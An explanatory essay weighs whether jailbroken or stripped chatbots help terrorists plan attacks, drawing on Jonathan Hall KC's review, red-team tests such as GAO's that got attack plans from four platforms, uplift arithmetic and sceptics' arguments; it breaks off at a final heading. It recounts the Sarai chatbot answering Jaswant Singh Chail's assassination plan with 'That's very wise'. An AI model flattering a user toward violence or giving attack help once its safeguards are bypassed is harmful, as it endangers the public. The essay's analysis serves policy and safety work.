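# Could Jailbroken Chatbots Help Terrorists Plan Attacks?

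## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound on request. Most people know it through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a vast body of text and composes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, including those for help with violence. The worry is that an extremist who gets around the refusals could get help with learning to use or adapt weapons, evading security, researching targets, and making chemical or biological agents.

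All four appear in an annex on generative AI that Jonathan Hall KC wrote for *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025). Hall, a barrister, was the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation from May 2019 until November 2026, when the former judge Rupert Jones succeeded him. The reviewer assesses whether terrorism laws are fair, effective and proportionate and reports to Parliament every year, according to the Home Office's *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed* (2026). Hall wrote in *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (2026) that the role comes with "privileged access to information and personnel", which makes him a credible source on plots and policing. He did not claim similar authority on the technology, and counted himself among "the technically ignorant". In the annex he examined a legal question, whether existing offences would cover terrorists who use AI, and he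 reported no tests of his own on attack planning.

### Hall's list and its conditions

Hall sorted the possible harms into seven categories. Five concern persuasion and the spread of content: faster production of propaganda, new forms of propaganda, chatbots that radicalise the people who talk to them, ways around automatic moderation on online platforms, and the slow damage disinformation does to public trust. The other two concern attacks. "Attack facilitation" covers research on events and locations, ways around security, and advice on using or adapting weapons or organising a terrorist cell. "Attack innovation" covers new methods. The standard example is finding and making harmful biological or chemical agents, and Hall also mentioned code for cyberattacks. He was more concerned about radicalisation by chatbot, which he judged the most difficult of the seven problems, and he thought existing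 law adequate for people who use AI to plan attacks.

Hall also hedged the list heavily, calling it "an open question" how much practical help the chatbots of the day could give and introducing the first three kinds of help with the words "in principle". In his account, a chatbot could save someone from having to download a manual, put complex instructions into plainer words, and stand in for a specialist the attacker would otherwise have to know. These gains "may be incremental rather than dramatic", he wrote, and probably matter more to lone attackers than to groups.

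Even a small gain for lone attackers is a concern, because by Hall's own account they dominate the threat in Great Britain. The gain would therefore apply to most of the people British counter-terrorism police worry about. The following year, Hall reported that there were 52 lone-actor attacks across the West in 2024, up from 32 in 2023.

Several things make even a small gain less likely. Language models make errors, called hallucinations, that sound as confident as their correct answers, and a would-be attacker may be unable to tell which instructions are wrong. The big models refuse such requests, and Hall thought getting around the refusals was possible but took time. Someone who types an attack plan into a company's website also risks the company reading it, and Hall expected this to deter some terrorists until models that run offline were readily available.

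Hall was more guarded still about biological and chemical agents. He said AI might help "given the right circumstances", by which he meant technical skills, access to a laboratory and equipment, and added that anyone hoping to turn that help into a weapon would need prior expertise. A footnote cites a 2023 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found no statistically significant difference in feasibility between attack plans made with language models and those made without them. The likely beneficiary for pathogens and toxins is therefore someone who already has training, whereas for ordinary weapons Hall had in mind someone with nobody to ask.

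The annex is also older than its July 2025 publication date suggests. Hall normally delivered his draft to the Home Secretary in November, so he probably finished writing in late 2024. He excluded AI agents, systems that carry out a series of tasks on their own. His "open question" was about the chatbots of 2024, and the models have improved a great deal since then.

### What the press made of it

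The news coverage dropped much of the hedging. *GenAI Could Be Weaponised by Extremists, Warns UK Watchdog*, Quinn's summary for the technology news site DIGIT, said in one sentence that, according to Hall's report, terrorists could get all four kinds of help "with the right genAI system, for example, a jailbroken chatbot". Quinn added the jailbroken chatbot. Hall did discuss jailbreaking, but in a passage on who might be criminally liable for what a model produces, and in the paragraphs on attacks he described having to get around refusals as an obstacle. Quinn left out the open question, the incremental gains, the errors, the fear of observation and the need for expertise. He also credited Hall with the phrase about terrorists becoming "more sophisticated with less effort", which in the annex describes the government's own counter-terrorism strategy.

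The news agency PA was blunter. It opened its story, which the John O'Groat Journal ran as *Terror laws watchdog warns of risk posed by extremists using AI*, by stating that terrorists "will use" AI to promote their ideologies and "plan atrocities". Hall did predict flatly, in his executive summary, that terrorists would exploit AI's ability to create text, images and sounds, but he made no such prediction about attack planning.

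Other coverage erred in the opposite direction. Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’* took its headline from a passage in which Hall set out what sceptics might say. He introduced that argument with "Some will say, plausibly", then gave the case against waiting, which is that the internet changed terrorism years before the law caught up. Computer Weekly also reported that Hall thought AI's effectiveness for biological and chemical agents "has been doubted", but in the annex those words refer to code for cyberattacks.

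Both the popular and the sceptical versions of the claim go further than Hall does. His writing roughly supports the view that help of these kinds is possible, that nobody had shown how significant it is, and that it is probably modest for ordinary attacks.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and two kinds of model

Hall treated only briefly what prevents a user from getting a harmful answer, but the question is relevant to Quinn's jailbroken chatbot. A safeguard, which many writers call a "guardrail", is any measure that keeps an AI system from giving harmful help. One safeguard is training a model to refuse. Another is a filter, a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks some of them. A third is monitoring accounts, so that the company can suspend a customer who keeps asking about explosives.

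A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Hall described a "peculiar industry" of people who work on this, making models more likely to produce terrorist content. A jailbreak changes whether the model answers, but it does not make the answer correct or supply the materials, skill or nerve that the user lacks. Nor does a model without safeguards push anyone towards violence by default, since its output, as Hall put it, overwhelmingly depends on whether the user asks about cake recipes or murder.

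The available safeguards depend on where the model runs. A commercial chatbot runs on its developer's servers, so the company receives every request. It can filter requests, close accounts, and try to block a newly discovered jailbreak for all users at once. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run privately and alter. Its developer can train it to refuse harmful requests before release, but afterwards sees none of the requests and has no accounts to suspend. Some people make stripped models, which are open-weight models altered so that they no longer refuse at all.

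This distinction matters for Hall's point about observation, which applies to commercial chatbots but hardly at all to a model on someone's own laptop. He wrote as though offline models were still to come, but his footnotes mention Llama, a Meta model that anyone could already download, and suggest that jailbreaking may be a particular problem with models of that type. The fear of being watched is therefore one of the weaker obstacles on his list, at least for users who know that offline models exist and can get a good enough one to run.

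### The one case Hall knew of

On Christmas morning in 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and told officers that he wanted to kill Queen Elizabeth II, according to Lee's BBC report *Man jailed in UK's first treason case for 40 years* (2023). He received nine years in prison for treason, with a further five on licence. The cause of his actions is hard to establish. In *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), the judge said that he had heard conflicting psychiatric evidence and that, before passing sentence, he had to decide what Chail's mental state had been.

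Chail had been exchanging messages with a chatbot "girlfriend" called Sarai. When he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the queen, the chatbot's reply began "That's very wise". Hall knew of no other case, in the UK or elsewhere, in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed attack planning with a user. Later plots have made that statement out of date. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) opens *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* with one of them, allegedly planned by a Montreal teenager.

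Even in late 2024, the case was weak evidence for the claim about attack planning. The exchange Hall quotes contains approval and flattery but no information Chail could have used. Hall discussed the case under radicalisation and called it "terrorism-adjacent". The case shows that a chatbot can encourage a disturbed person who has a violent plan. That is a real danger, but a different one from teaching the person how to carry it out.

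If chatbots start to replace other sources of instruction, the change may be hard to see in court records. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, and prosecutors use it against people who keep bomb manuals and similar texts. Hall suggested that people who can ask a chatbot will have less reason to keep such files, and that prosecutions under section 58 may decline as a result. The law would still cover instructions that a user obtained from a chatbot. But someone who uses a general model does not possess the model, and Hall doubted that training oneself with one would count as receiving terrorist training, since no other person provides it. Convictions for possessing manuals could therefore fall without any reduction in the danger. By Hall's count, prosecutors in England and Wales proceeded against only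 eight people in 2024 with terrorist manuals as the principal offence.

Hall's next annual report, published in spring 2026, adds almost nothing on attack planning with AI. He described the notable plots and prosecutions of 2024 without mentioning chatbots. This is weak evidence against the idea that AI was already common in British plots that year, because he was reviewing the use of legal powers and had no particular reason to record what software a defendant had used. The one development on AI is that in December 2025 the government accepted his recommendation to consider a law against computer programs designed to stir up racial or religious hatred. He left the digital side of terrorism as the theme of his final annual report.

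### Uplift

Judging how dangerous the chatbots are requires knowing how much they help, while deciding whether the law covers AI-assisted plots does not. The standard measure of that help is uplift, which is how much better a person does with an AI system than with the other sources available to them, such as the web. For a given person and task, uplift can be written as the chance of success with the AI system minus the chance of success with only those other sources.

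*Uplift = (chance of success with AI and the web) − (chance of success with the web alone)*

Public discussion tends to forget the second term. Manuals, videos, maps and forums were online long before chatbots, and a person without a chatbot can still use them. Suppose that 30 in 100 people could complete a planning task with a search engine alone, and that 34 in 100 similar people could do so with both a search engine and a chatbot. The uplift would be four percentage points, regardless of how alarming the chatbot's answers look.

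In many tests of chatbots, testers pose as attackers, ask for help and count the usable responses, meaning the answers they judge helpful to an attacker. This count doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't compare the user's chances of success with and without the chatbot. A model might give usable responses to nine questions in ten and still provide no uplift, because the user could find the same facts with a short search and be just as likely to succeed. Both chances might instead be close to zero, if the user cannot get the materials or lacks the practical skill. Uplift can even be negative, if the chatbot makes a plausible error that a decent manual would have helped the user avoid. A usable response does show that the safeguards failed on that occasion, and most scenarios in which a chatbot helps an attacker require one.

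A claim about uplift also has to specify the task, since uplift on one step of an attack can be far larger than uplift on the whole. Suppose an attack has three steps, and a person has a 50% chance of producing a sound plan, a 10% chance of then obtaining what the plan requires, and a 20% chance of then carrying it out. The chance of completing all three is 1%. If a chatbot raises the first figure to 80% and leaves the others unchanged, the uplift is 30 percentage points on planning but 0.6 points on the whole attack, which now has a 1.6% chance of success. Successful attacks have also become 60% more likely, so among 1,000 people who try, the expected number of successes rises from 10 to 16. Whether that effect is small or terrible depends mostly on how many people try and how many victims each successful attack would have, which is one reason people who agree about what chatbots can do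 still disagree about the danger.

Researchers cannot run this experiment with real attacks, but they can run a controlled trial. They give some people access to AI, withhold it from similar people, and compare how the two groups do on a safe substitute for the task. The RAND study in Hall's footnote made roughly this kind of comparison, measuring the feasibility of written plans. Carrying out an attack takes more than a plan that experts rate as feasible. Also, a difference that is not statistically significant may still be real if the study was too small to detect it. With 100 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce the gap between 30 and 34 successes in the earlier example.

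The definition also compares how someone who is already trying would fare with and without AI, so it leaves out any effect AI has on how many people try. If Sarai's replies to Chail had an effect, it was of this kind. The web is also not always the right comparison. A member of an organised group may have an experienced bomb-maker to ask, in which case a chatbot adds little. A lone attacker has no such person, which is presumably why Hall expected lone attackers to gain more.

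## The view that chatbots already give attackers practical help

Hall left open how much practical help a chatbot could give, but some people now think the evidence shows it is enough to matter. Adam Hadley is executive director of Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that tested AI models on questions an attacker might ask and announced the results in *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026). Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in Nigeria, about how their factions used AI. Imran Ahmed heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group whose research found that most chatbots helped plan violent attacks. Maggie Hassan, a Democratic US senator, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, how people could misuse commercial AI tools. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported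 that investigators had obtained feasible attack plans from all four platforms they tried.

These four people disagree about who gains most and what to do, but they rely on much the same argument. Some of its steps have much better support than others.

### From intent to capability

The argument starts from the idea that many people want to do serious harm but few know how. In *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, Klempner (2026) argued that lack of capability has historically limited mass-casualty attacks more than lack of motivation has. Klempner has a commercial interest in the subject because he works for Alice, a company that tests AI models for safety, but he also gives the fullest version of the argument. He compares would-be attackers to people who can't program but now build apps by describing what they want to an AI model. The comparison works better for bombs than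 for knives or cars, since a knife attack takes little instruction and a chatbot can therefore add less.

A chatbot can help attackers by gathering scattered public information into one plan. People who hold this view don't claim that the information is secret. GAO conceded that what its investigators obtained "wasn't new", but stressed that the platforms had combined it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. In *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), Hadley similarly told the German broadcaster DW that a determined person will find most of the information eventually, but that the models change "speed, ease and comprehensiveness".

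Hadley worries more about chatbots' ability to hold a conversation. He told DW that finding a bomb-making manual is one thing, but it is "quite another to have a bomb-making coach". Someone whose device or experiment fails can describe the problem to a chatbot and ask what went wrong, which a manual does not allow. Klempner cites research that classed 52.9% of lone actors involved in plots and attacks between 1990 and 2012 as socially isolated, and he says that nearly half of lone actors already consult manuals and technical papers. If he is right, many of these people had the texts but no one to ask. Organised movements sometimes provided that help. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that people in conflict zones used to encourage and guide attackers abroad over social media, and that lone actors have "to a certain extent" moved to AI for this support.

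It is less certain that chatbots coach well. Klempner's example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995. Aum had money and motivation but still failed often because it lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to pass on in writing. Written instructions were not enough for Aum, so written answers from a chatbot might not have been enough either. Klempner claimed only that a model "may be able to" diagnose a failure. One of Juelich's interviewees was more confident. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," he told her, in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). His faction may have received accurate answers, but users who trust a chatbot that much are also the most exposed to the confident errors Hall described.

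Chatbots also work in many languages, so an attacker who can't read an English manual might still learn what is in it. This is plausible, but people who hold this view have offered little evidence for it. Tech Against Terrorism tested models only in English and called its results a "deliberately conservative floor" partly for that reason. Calling them a floor assumes that other languages would add to the danger, which an English-only test could not show.

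The final step is from a small advantage for each user to a larger number of capable attackers. Klempner makes it by considering the people who give up. Each time the effort that a plot requires doubles, he wrote, roughly half of the would-be attackers drop out. If so, the number who persist is inversely proportional to the effort:

*Number who persist = a constant ÷ effort required*

A chatbot that halved the effort would then double the number of people who see a plot through. One that cut the effort by a fifth would raise the number by a quarter, say from 100 people to 125. The exact rule deserves little weight, because most people who abandon a plot early go unnoticed, so nobody can count them properly. The direction of the effect is easier to believe, since people tend to give up on difficult projects and help makes that less likely. A controlled trial could easily miss this effect,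 because volunteers' reasons for finishing or quitting differ from those of attackers.

Klempner's argument doesn't require a dramatic improvement in anyone's abilities, only a modest effect on many people. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, predicted that the effect of AI would probably be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The institute meant this as a corrective to worst-case speculation, but it is consistent with Klempner's argument.

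### Lone attackers and organised groups

Hadley is mostly talking about individuals, especially young ones. He told DW that people who used to lack "time, resources or ability" can now get much further, much faster, and that a large proportion of newly radicalised people in Europe, the UK and the US are teenagers or children. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Hassan also describes a single terrorist, who logs on and in less than 12 hours has "a concrete playbook" for a deadly attack. That figure comes from GAO's investigators, who needed at most 12 hours on each platform. GAO noted that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. An isolated teenager might take much longer or stop at the first refusal.

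Juelich focuses on organised groups. She told AFP, in an interview in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that the Nigerian factions had "really institutionalised" AI, with dedicated units and organised training. She thinks public discussion focuses too much on chemical and biological weapons and too little on what she calls the "operational middle ground", where militants use chatbots to solve everyday problems and improve what they can already do.

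Hall expects groups to gain less than lone attackers, which is probably right for planning advice considered alone, but groups are also better able to act on the advice. In the earlier three-step example, a chatbot that raised a lone attacker's chance of a sound plan by 30 percentage points added only 0.6 points to the chance of a successful attack. A group might already have a 70% chance of a sound plan, which a chatbot raises to 80%. If the group has a 60% chance of obtaining what it needs and a 70% chance of carrying out the plan, its overall chance of success rises from 29.4% to 33.6%. That 4.2-point gain is seven times the lone attacker's, even though the chatbot improved the group's chance of a sound plan by only a third as much. The numbers are invented, but planning help generally benefits people more if they can do the rest. There are also far fewer groups than individuals, so the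 example doesn't show which danger is larger overall.

### What they want done

Hadley would rather intervene in how models spread and how developers evaluate them than ban open-weight models. His organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, asks developers to test for terrorism risks as a separate category before release, and to train models to refuse more than the most recognisable threats. It asks governments to treat the circulation of stripped models as a major national-security concern and to track their distribution. It says official reviews of new models concentrate on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks and treat terrorism as secondary. The organisation has also offered to help developers with terrorism testing, so it has some stake in the recommendation.

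Juelich wants companies to test their systems against trained groups whose members share methods and keep coming back, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Tech Against Terrorism, by contrast, asked each model single questions with no follow-up. Juelich also wants companies, governments and researchers to share evidence sooner. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner she would create a "fusion center" for sharing evidence, where officials with security clearance and AI company representatives could combine classified intelligence, company data and outside research.

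Klempner proposes that commercial chatbot companies give advanced scientific help only to users who have verified their identity to some degree. He expects the loss of anonymity alone to deter some attackers. An obvious problem is that good safeguards at one company don't protect society if other companies neglect theirs. As Juelich told the Washington Examiner, "We are only as strong as the weakest one." Klempner would answer that people quit when switching to another model takes effort. He is probably right about some lone attackers, but this is a poor answer for a group with trained people and paid subscriptions on several platforms, which is how former members described the Boko Haram factions.

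Ahmed objects to relying on the companies' word. In October 2026 his organisation said that he had testified to New York City Council on AI safety. By its summary, his message was that big technology companies' promises fall short.

Hassan has the most direct power to act. In *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, Mascaro (2026) reported for the Associated Press that she will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and that one of her first hearings will cover AI risks and ways to improve safety. Her record gives only a rough idea of what she might do. According to Senator Hassan's office, she helped introduce a bill on extreme risks, such as AI-enabled chemical, biological and cyber attacks by foreign adversaries, and has backed prize competitions for AI security.

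Some Republicans share the concern. Andy Ogles, who chairs the cyber subcommittee of the House Homeland Security Committee, attended a demonstration of how people could get help with terrorism from AI tools, and said afterwards that it increased the probability "that the wrong person gets their hands on this". A Republican bill is pending in the Senate committee that Hassan will chair, according to LegiScan's *US SB4762* (2026). The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to publish an annual assessment of terrorist use of generative AI, according to *Sen. Rick Scott Introduces Legislation to Track Terrorist Organizations* (2026), from Senator Rick Scott's office. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

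### What would have happened without AI

The main objection to this view is that the evidence does not show what difference chatbots made, only what they said in tests and what militants testified to using. Yuri Neves of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, told DW that much of the discussion is about whether AI gives people information they could not otherwise get, and whether that makes a qualitative difference. HSToday noted that Juelich's study does not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. GAO ran one test on each of four platforms and none without AI, so its "weeks or months" is an estimate of how long the planning would otherwise take.

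Tech Against Terrorism says it has documented more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in terrorism or mass violence, with links to more than 70 deaths. This count doesn't show how much difference AI made, because some of those attackers might have killed just as many people with a search engine. The number of cases would also rise even if AI made no difference, because more people use it each year. Dass told DW that he expects many more attacks to involve AI in some way, but he would not predict many more attacks overall, and he doubted that AI alone would make them succeed.

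Hadley's camp can partly answer this objection. They can accept that the information was already available, because their claim is about how quickly and easily people can use it. Tech Against Terrorism also took the web into account, and judged that around a third of the responses gave help "beyond what is easily found by web search". That makes its result more informative than a count of usable responses, but it is still a judgement about answers. Nobody observed whether those answers would help a person get further than a web browser would.

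Juelich's interviewees said that their factions had organised training in AI, paid for subscriptions and controlled who could use the tools. This effort is decent evidence that the militants found AI valuable. The interviewees also described more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks with fewer fighters, but their accounts are weaker evidence that AI caused these improvements. Foreign jihadists came to the camps to teach the factions to use AI, and they may have improved the factions' bombs in other ways. Juelich notes that such contacts have long spread weapons skills and battlefield tactics between groups.

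Hersman adds that governments should get ahead of the problem, because otherwise they will be studying it "in hindsight". That is a good reason to take cheap precautions, such as better testing, before the evidence is complete, but it doesn't show how much chatbots help attackers.

Several findings would count heavily against this view. If a large controlled trial of planning and troubleshooting found that untrained people with AI did no better than those without it and gave up just as often, it would be hard to maintain that chatbots work as coaches or keep people from quitting. Investigators could also compare plots by similar people who did and did not use chatbots, although chat logs may help police catch the users, which would skew the sample. Juelich's case would be weaker if comparable factions without AI had improved just as much over the same years. The argument as a whole would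 look wrong if extremists' use of AI kept spreading for several years while untrained attackers became no more competent.

Hassan's own prediction is harder to check. She said that if Congress does not act, it is "a question of when — not if" someone will use AI to plan and carry out a major attack. She gave no date, so no number of years without such an attack could prove her wrong, and a major attack involving AI would fulfil the prediction even if the AI had made no difference. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) came closer to the point in dispute in a March letter asking GAO what is known about how AI has changed extremists' ability to conduct terrorist activities. A good answer would be more useful for judging this argument than another covert test.

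## The view that the gain is small and other things limit terrorism

Sceptics accept that extremists use chatbots, and most accept that this saves them time, but they doubt that it changes how many attacks succeed or how many people die. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke compared Islamic State's use of AI with its use of earlier technologies. They concluded that AI makes the worst imaginable attacks worse, but only moderately raises the severity of the likelier ones. Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian reached a similar judgement in work published by CSIS, the Washington institute that predicted a cumulative effect. According to HSToday's *Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Terrorism by Expanding Existing Threats*, they think AI will probably strengthen existing trends more than it creates new kinds of terrorism.

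These are moderate positions. Broekaert and Clarke warn that small efficiencies can add up to large effects, and Hall's caution about "incremental" gains is consistent with their paper. The case for scepticism consists of several separate arguments, some of which have held up much better over time than others.

### Instructions were available before AI

In *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat?*, Wells (2024) reviewed the ways terrorists might use generative AI and found that nearly all of them improved on something terrorists could already do by other means. Wells is a security consultant who used to head research at the United Nations' counter-terrorism directorate.

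Broekaert and Clarke read discussions on Islamic State's main chat server and found few about using AI to plan attacks. In those, supporters mostly used chatbots as everyone else does, to break complicated material into manageable steps. If these people would have worked through the original material anyway, the gain from using a chatbot is small.

Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026) that making information easier to get raises the chance that someone will use it, even if it was already public. Some answers in Tech Against Terrorism's test also went beyond what an easy web search would find. These points refute the claim that chatbots give no uplift when the information is public, but they leave open how large the uplift is. It is probably close to zero for someone patient enough to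 work through manuals, and larger for someone who would give up on them.

Wells also thought that relying on chatbots seemed just as likely to make terrorist activities harder as easier, because chatbots so often made things up. That was reasonable in March 2024, but models have become far more accurate since then. Although a single error can still ruin a dangerous project, it is no longer plausible that the errors cancel out the help on most tasks.

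### Most attacks are simple

Many of the deadliest recent attacks in the West required very little technical knowledge. A gunman killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016, and a man drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, killing 14. Broekaert and Clarke point out that the New Orleans attacker had scouted the area with smart glasses, so he was willing to use new technology. But the glasses were incidental to the attack, and people would learn little from a chatbot about driving a truck into a crowd.

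Brobst draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, that terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives. He thinks AI is most likely to cause deaths by making conventional attacks more effective. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing, in which he counts five deaths, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168, and the San Bernardino shooting, which killed 14, with Islamic State's attacks in Paris, which killed 130. In his view, the differences in deaths come largely from knowledge, planning and logistics, and AI can help with all of these.

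His examples support him less than he suggests. The Boston bombers had instructions from a published source. By Brobst's account, the Oklahoma City bombers had manuals, but they also had military training. The Paris attackers had accomplices and the backing of an organisation. A chatbot might help someone who lacks instructions, but it can't give them military training or recruit accomplices for them.

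How much a chatbot would help attackers depends largely on why they choose simple methods. Better advice about bombs changes little for those who use a car or a rifle because it does what they want, but a chatbot could shift some attackers who lack the ability to do anything more ambitious towards deadlier methods. There are surely attackers of both kinds, and nobody has good figures on the proportions. In the sceptics' favour, a chatbot might also persuade someone who would have used a car to try something complicated, which then fails or gets him caught.

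Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, takes the more worrying possibility seriously. He used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist groups, and he discloses a commercial interest as co-founder of Cinder, which sells safety tools to AI companies. He draws an analogy with programming, where AI has turned "mediocre engineers into good ones and non-engineers into builders". He argues that helping less skilled people matters as much as making the most skilled more capable. He also expects attacks with partly autonomous drones within a few years, because terrorists often don't mind hitting the wrong people, so they can use crude tools that an army would reject. If that happens, today's simple attacks will not be a reliable basis for predicting later ones.

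### Materials, practice and nerve

The best sceptical argument is that most plots lack something other than information. An attacker has to obtain materials, acquire practical skill, stay unnoticed and go through with the attack. Broekaert and Clarke draw on older research on tacit knowledge by Brian Jackson and Michael Kenney. Kenney considered this knowledge far more valuable to terrorists than written instructions, which is why groups put so much effort into learning by doing.

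Islamic State's vehicle bombs are the main example. In the mid-2010s the group's members in Iraq and Syria made these weapons steadily more lethal through trial and error. Towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, the bombs' quality fell and the attacks became less deadly. Broekaert and Clarke attribute this mainly to the loss of know-how when skilled engineers died. The besieged group was presumably short of materials and time as well, so the case isn't a clean test. Still, the group could not easily replace these engineers despite its years of experience, which suggests that a document would not have replaced them either. Skilled people are also hard to replace in laboratories, perhaps even more so.

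Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a project has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success regardless of how the others turn out.

*Chance of completing the project = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%*

If a chatbot raises the chance of success at one of the five steps to 90%, the overall chance rises only to about 6%. Even making that step certain would add little more, which supports the sceptics' view that the gain is small.

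Suppose instead that the chatbot raises the chance of success at every step to 70%. No single step improves as much as in the first case, but the overall chance rises to about 17%, more than five times where it started. This supports the sceptics' opponents, who see a chatbot as an adviser someone can consult throughout a project. So the two sides could agree about how good a chatbot's plans are and still disagree about the danger, because they disagree about how many other steps it helps with.

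Brobst thinks chatbots can help with several of these limits. He says that technical incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failed attacks, and that better access to information can overcome them. This is more convincing for incompetence than for logistics. A chatbot can explain why something went wrong and suggest how to organise a purchase, but it does not supply money or a place to work, and its users still have to practise. But sceptics may be too quick to assume that a chatbot cannot give someone the nerve to act. Chail's chatbot praised his plan, and for some people encouragement may matter more than instruction.

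The assumption that the steps are independent may also be wrong. A careful and capable person tends to do better at every step, so a small number of such people, who need a chatbot least, probably account for a large share of successes. Less capable people have weaknesses at many steps, and a chatbot would make little difference to them unless it helped with most of those weaknesses.

### What terrorists adopt

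Another argument is that violent groups are selective about the technologies they adopt. Audrey Kurth Cronin, a researcher whose work Broekaert and Clarke use, found that these groups tend to choose ones that are cheap, simple, portable, easy to hide and sold in shops. Wells adds that they also consider whether a tool suits their ideology and usual methods, and that the setting in which they operate matters. He cites an October 2023 study of the British far right, which found no serious or sustained interest in using AI to achieve the movement's goals. Much of the discussion consisted of complaints about "woke" language models.

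Predictions that ignored other limits on terrorism have often failed. In 2018 a Finnish security firm said it had "concrete evidence" that Islamic State was considering replacing suicide bombers with self-driving cars. Broekaert and Clarke report that terrorists have yet to use a self-driving car to deliver explosives.

Islamic State's official guidance on AI did not discuss planning attacks. In June 2025, the magazine of its Afghan branch declared AI a religious duty for every Muslim, but soon retracted this as a mistake. The magazine's articles covered privacy and propaganda, and recommended uses such as finding ideas for a modest-fashion business. On the chat server, Broekaert and Clarke did see supporters trying chatbots for help with explosives and cyberattacks, but they could not tell whether any of it had worked.

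This argument is weaker now that chatbots meet Cronin's criteria fairly well. They are cheap, easy to use and already on people's phones. When Wells wrote, generative AI was still fairly new, and he could reasonably expect uneven adoption. Byman and Subrahmanian describe terrorists as "capable adopters", though rarely pioneers, and capable adopters have few reasons to avoid a tool that is so simple and widely used.

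Slow adoption may also be just a delay. In 2007 Fishman and his colleagues at West Point, the US military academy, wondered why al-Qaeda was making so little use of social media. Three years later the group was adopting it in earnest. Broekaert and Clarke themselves describe a pattern in which terrorists experiment clumsily, refine what they have, and then make a breakthrough that the authorities scramble to counter. If that is right, a magazine with silly advice is roughly what one would expect early on, whether or not anything worse follows. They also quote the analyst Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, who admits that he dismissed early concerns about drones. He had imagined terrorists trying to copy American military drones, but Islamic State adapted small ones.

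The newest evidence mostly contradicts the claim that terrorists have little interest in AI. ICCT has identified at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) reports that former Boko Haram members told her they had started using AI years ago. Byman, who edited her article, wrote in his introduction that terrorist groups are "eagerly turning to" AI for far more than propaganda. This is consistent with expecting no new kind of terrorism, as he does, but the sceptics' case now has to rest on the effects of AI.

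Two of Wells's more specific expectations look dated. He thought that building a full "terrorist GPT", a chatbot designed to radicalise and recruit, would take more skill and computing power than most terrorists had. Even then, as he noted, researchers had undone the safety training of a Meta model for less than $200, and Broekaert and Clarke now say that people without technical training are increasingly able to customise models. Building a chatbot that recruits as well as a skilled human is still harder than customising a model. Wells also expected individual supporters, not organisations, to take the lead in using AI. That describes Islamic State's online followers well, but not the Boko Haram factions that Juelich studied.

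### The risk of leaving a record

A plotter who uses a commercial chatbot also tells a company about the plot. Broekaert and Clarke discuss this risk using the political scientist Jacob Shapiro's book *The Terrorist's Dilemma*. Shapiro argues that terrorists need to communicate to organise anything, but every message gives the authorities another chance to find them, and security takes time away from preparing the attack. Chatbot records have already helped to expose some plotters.

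Suppose that one step in the five-step example is staying undetected, and that a chatbot raises the chance of success at each of the other four from 50% to 70%. If the record it leaves cuts the chance of staying undetected from 50% to 20%, the overall chance of success is about 5%, compared with 3% for someone who didn't use a chatbot. If the chance of staying undetected falls below about 13%, the chatbot makes the attack less likely to succeed. These numbers are also invented, but they show how good monitoring could cancel most of the benefit of good advice.

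There are two good replies. First, a chatbot can replace a human adviser. Islamic State has used "virtual planners", operatives who coach attackers online, and intelligence agencies look for their messages. Broekaert and Clarke think a private chatbot could ease Shapiro's dilemma by giving supporters advice without that exposure. Second, plotters can use offline models. One Islamic State supporter recommended them on the server because they would not send questions to companies that "may report you to the feds". Police might still find the conversations if they seize the computer, but only after they have identified a suspect.

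### What would change the sceptics' minds

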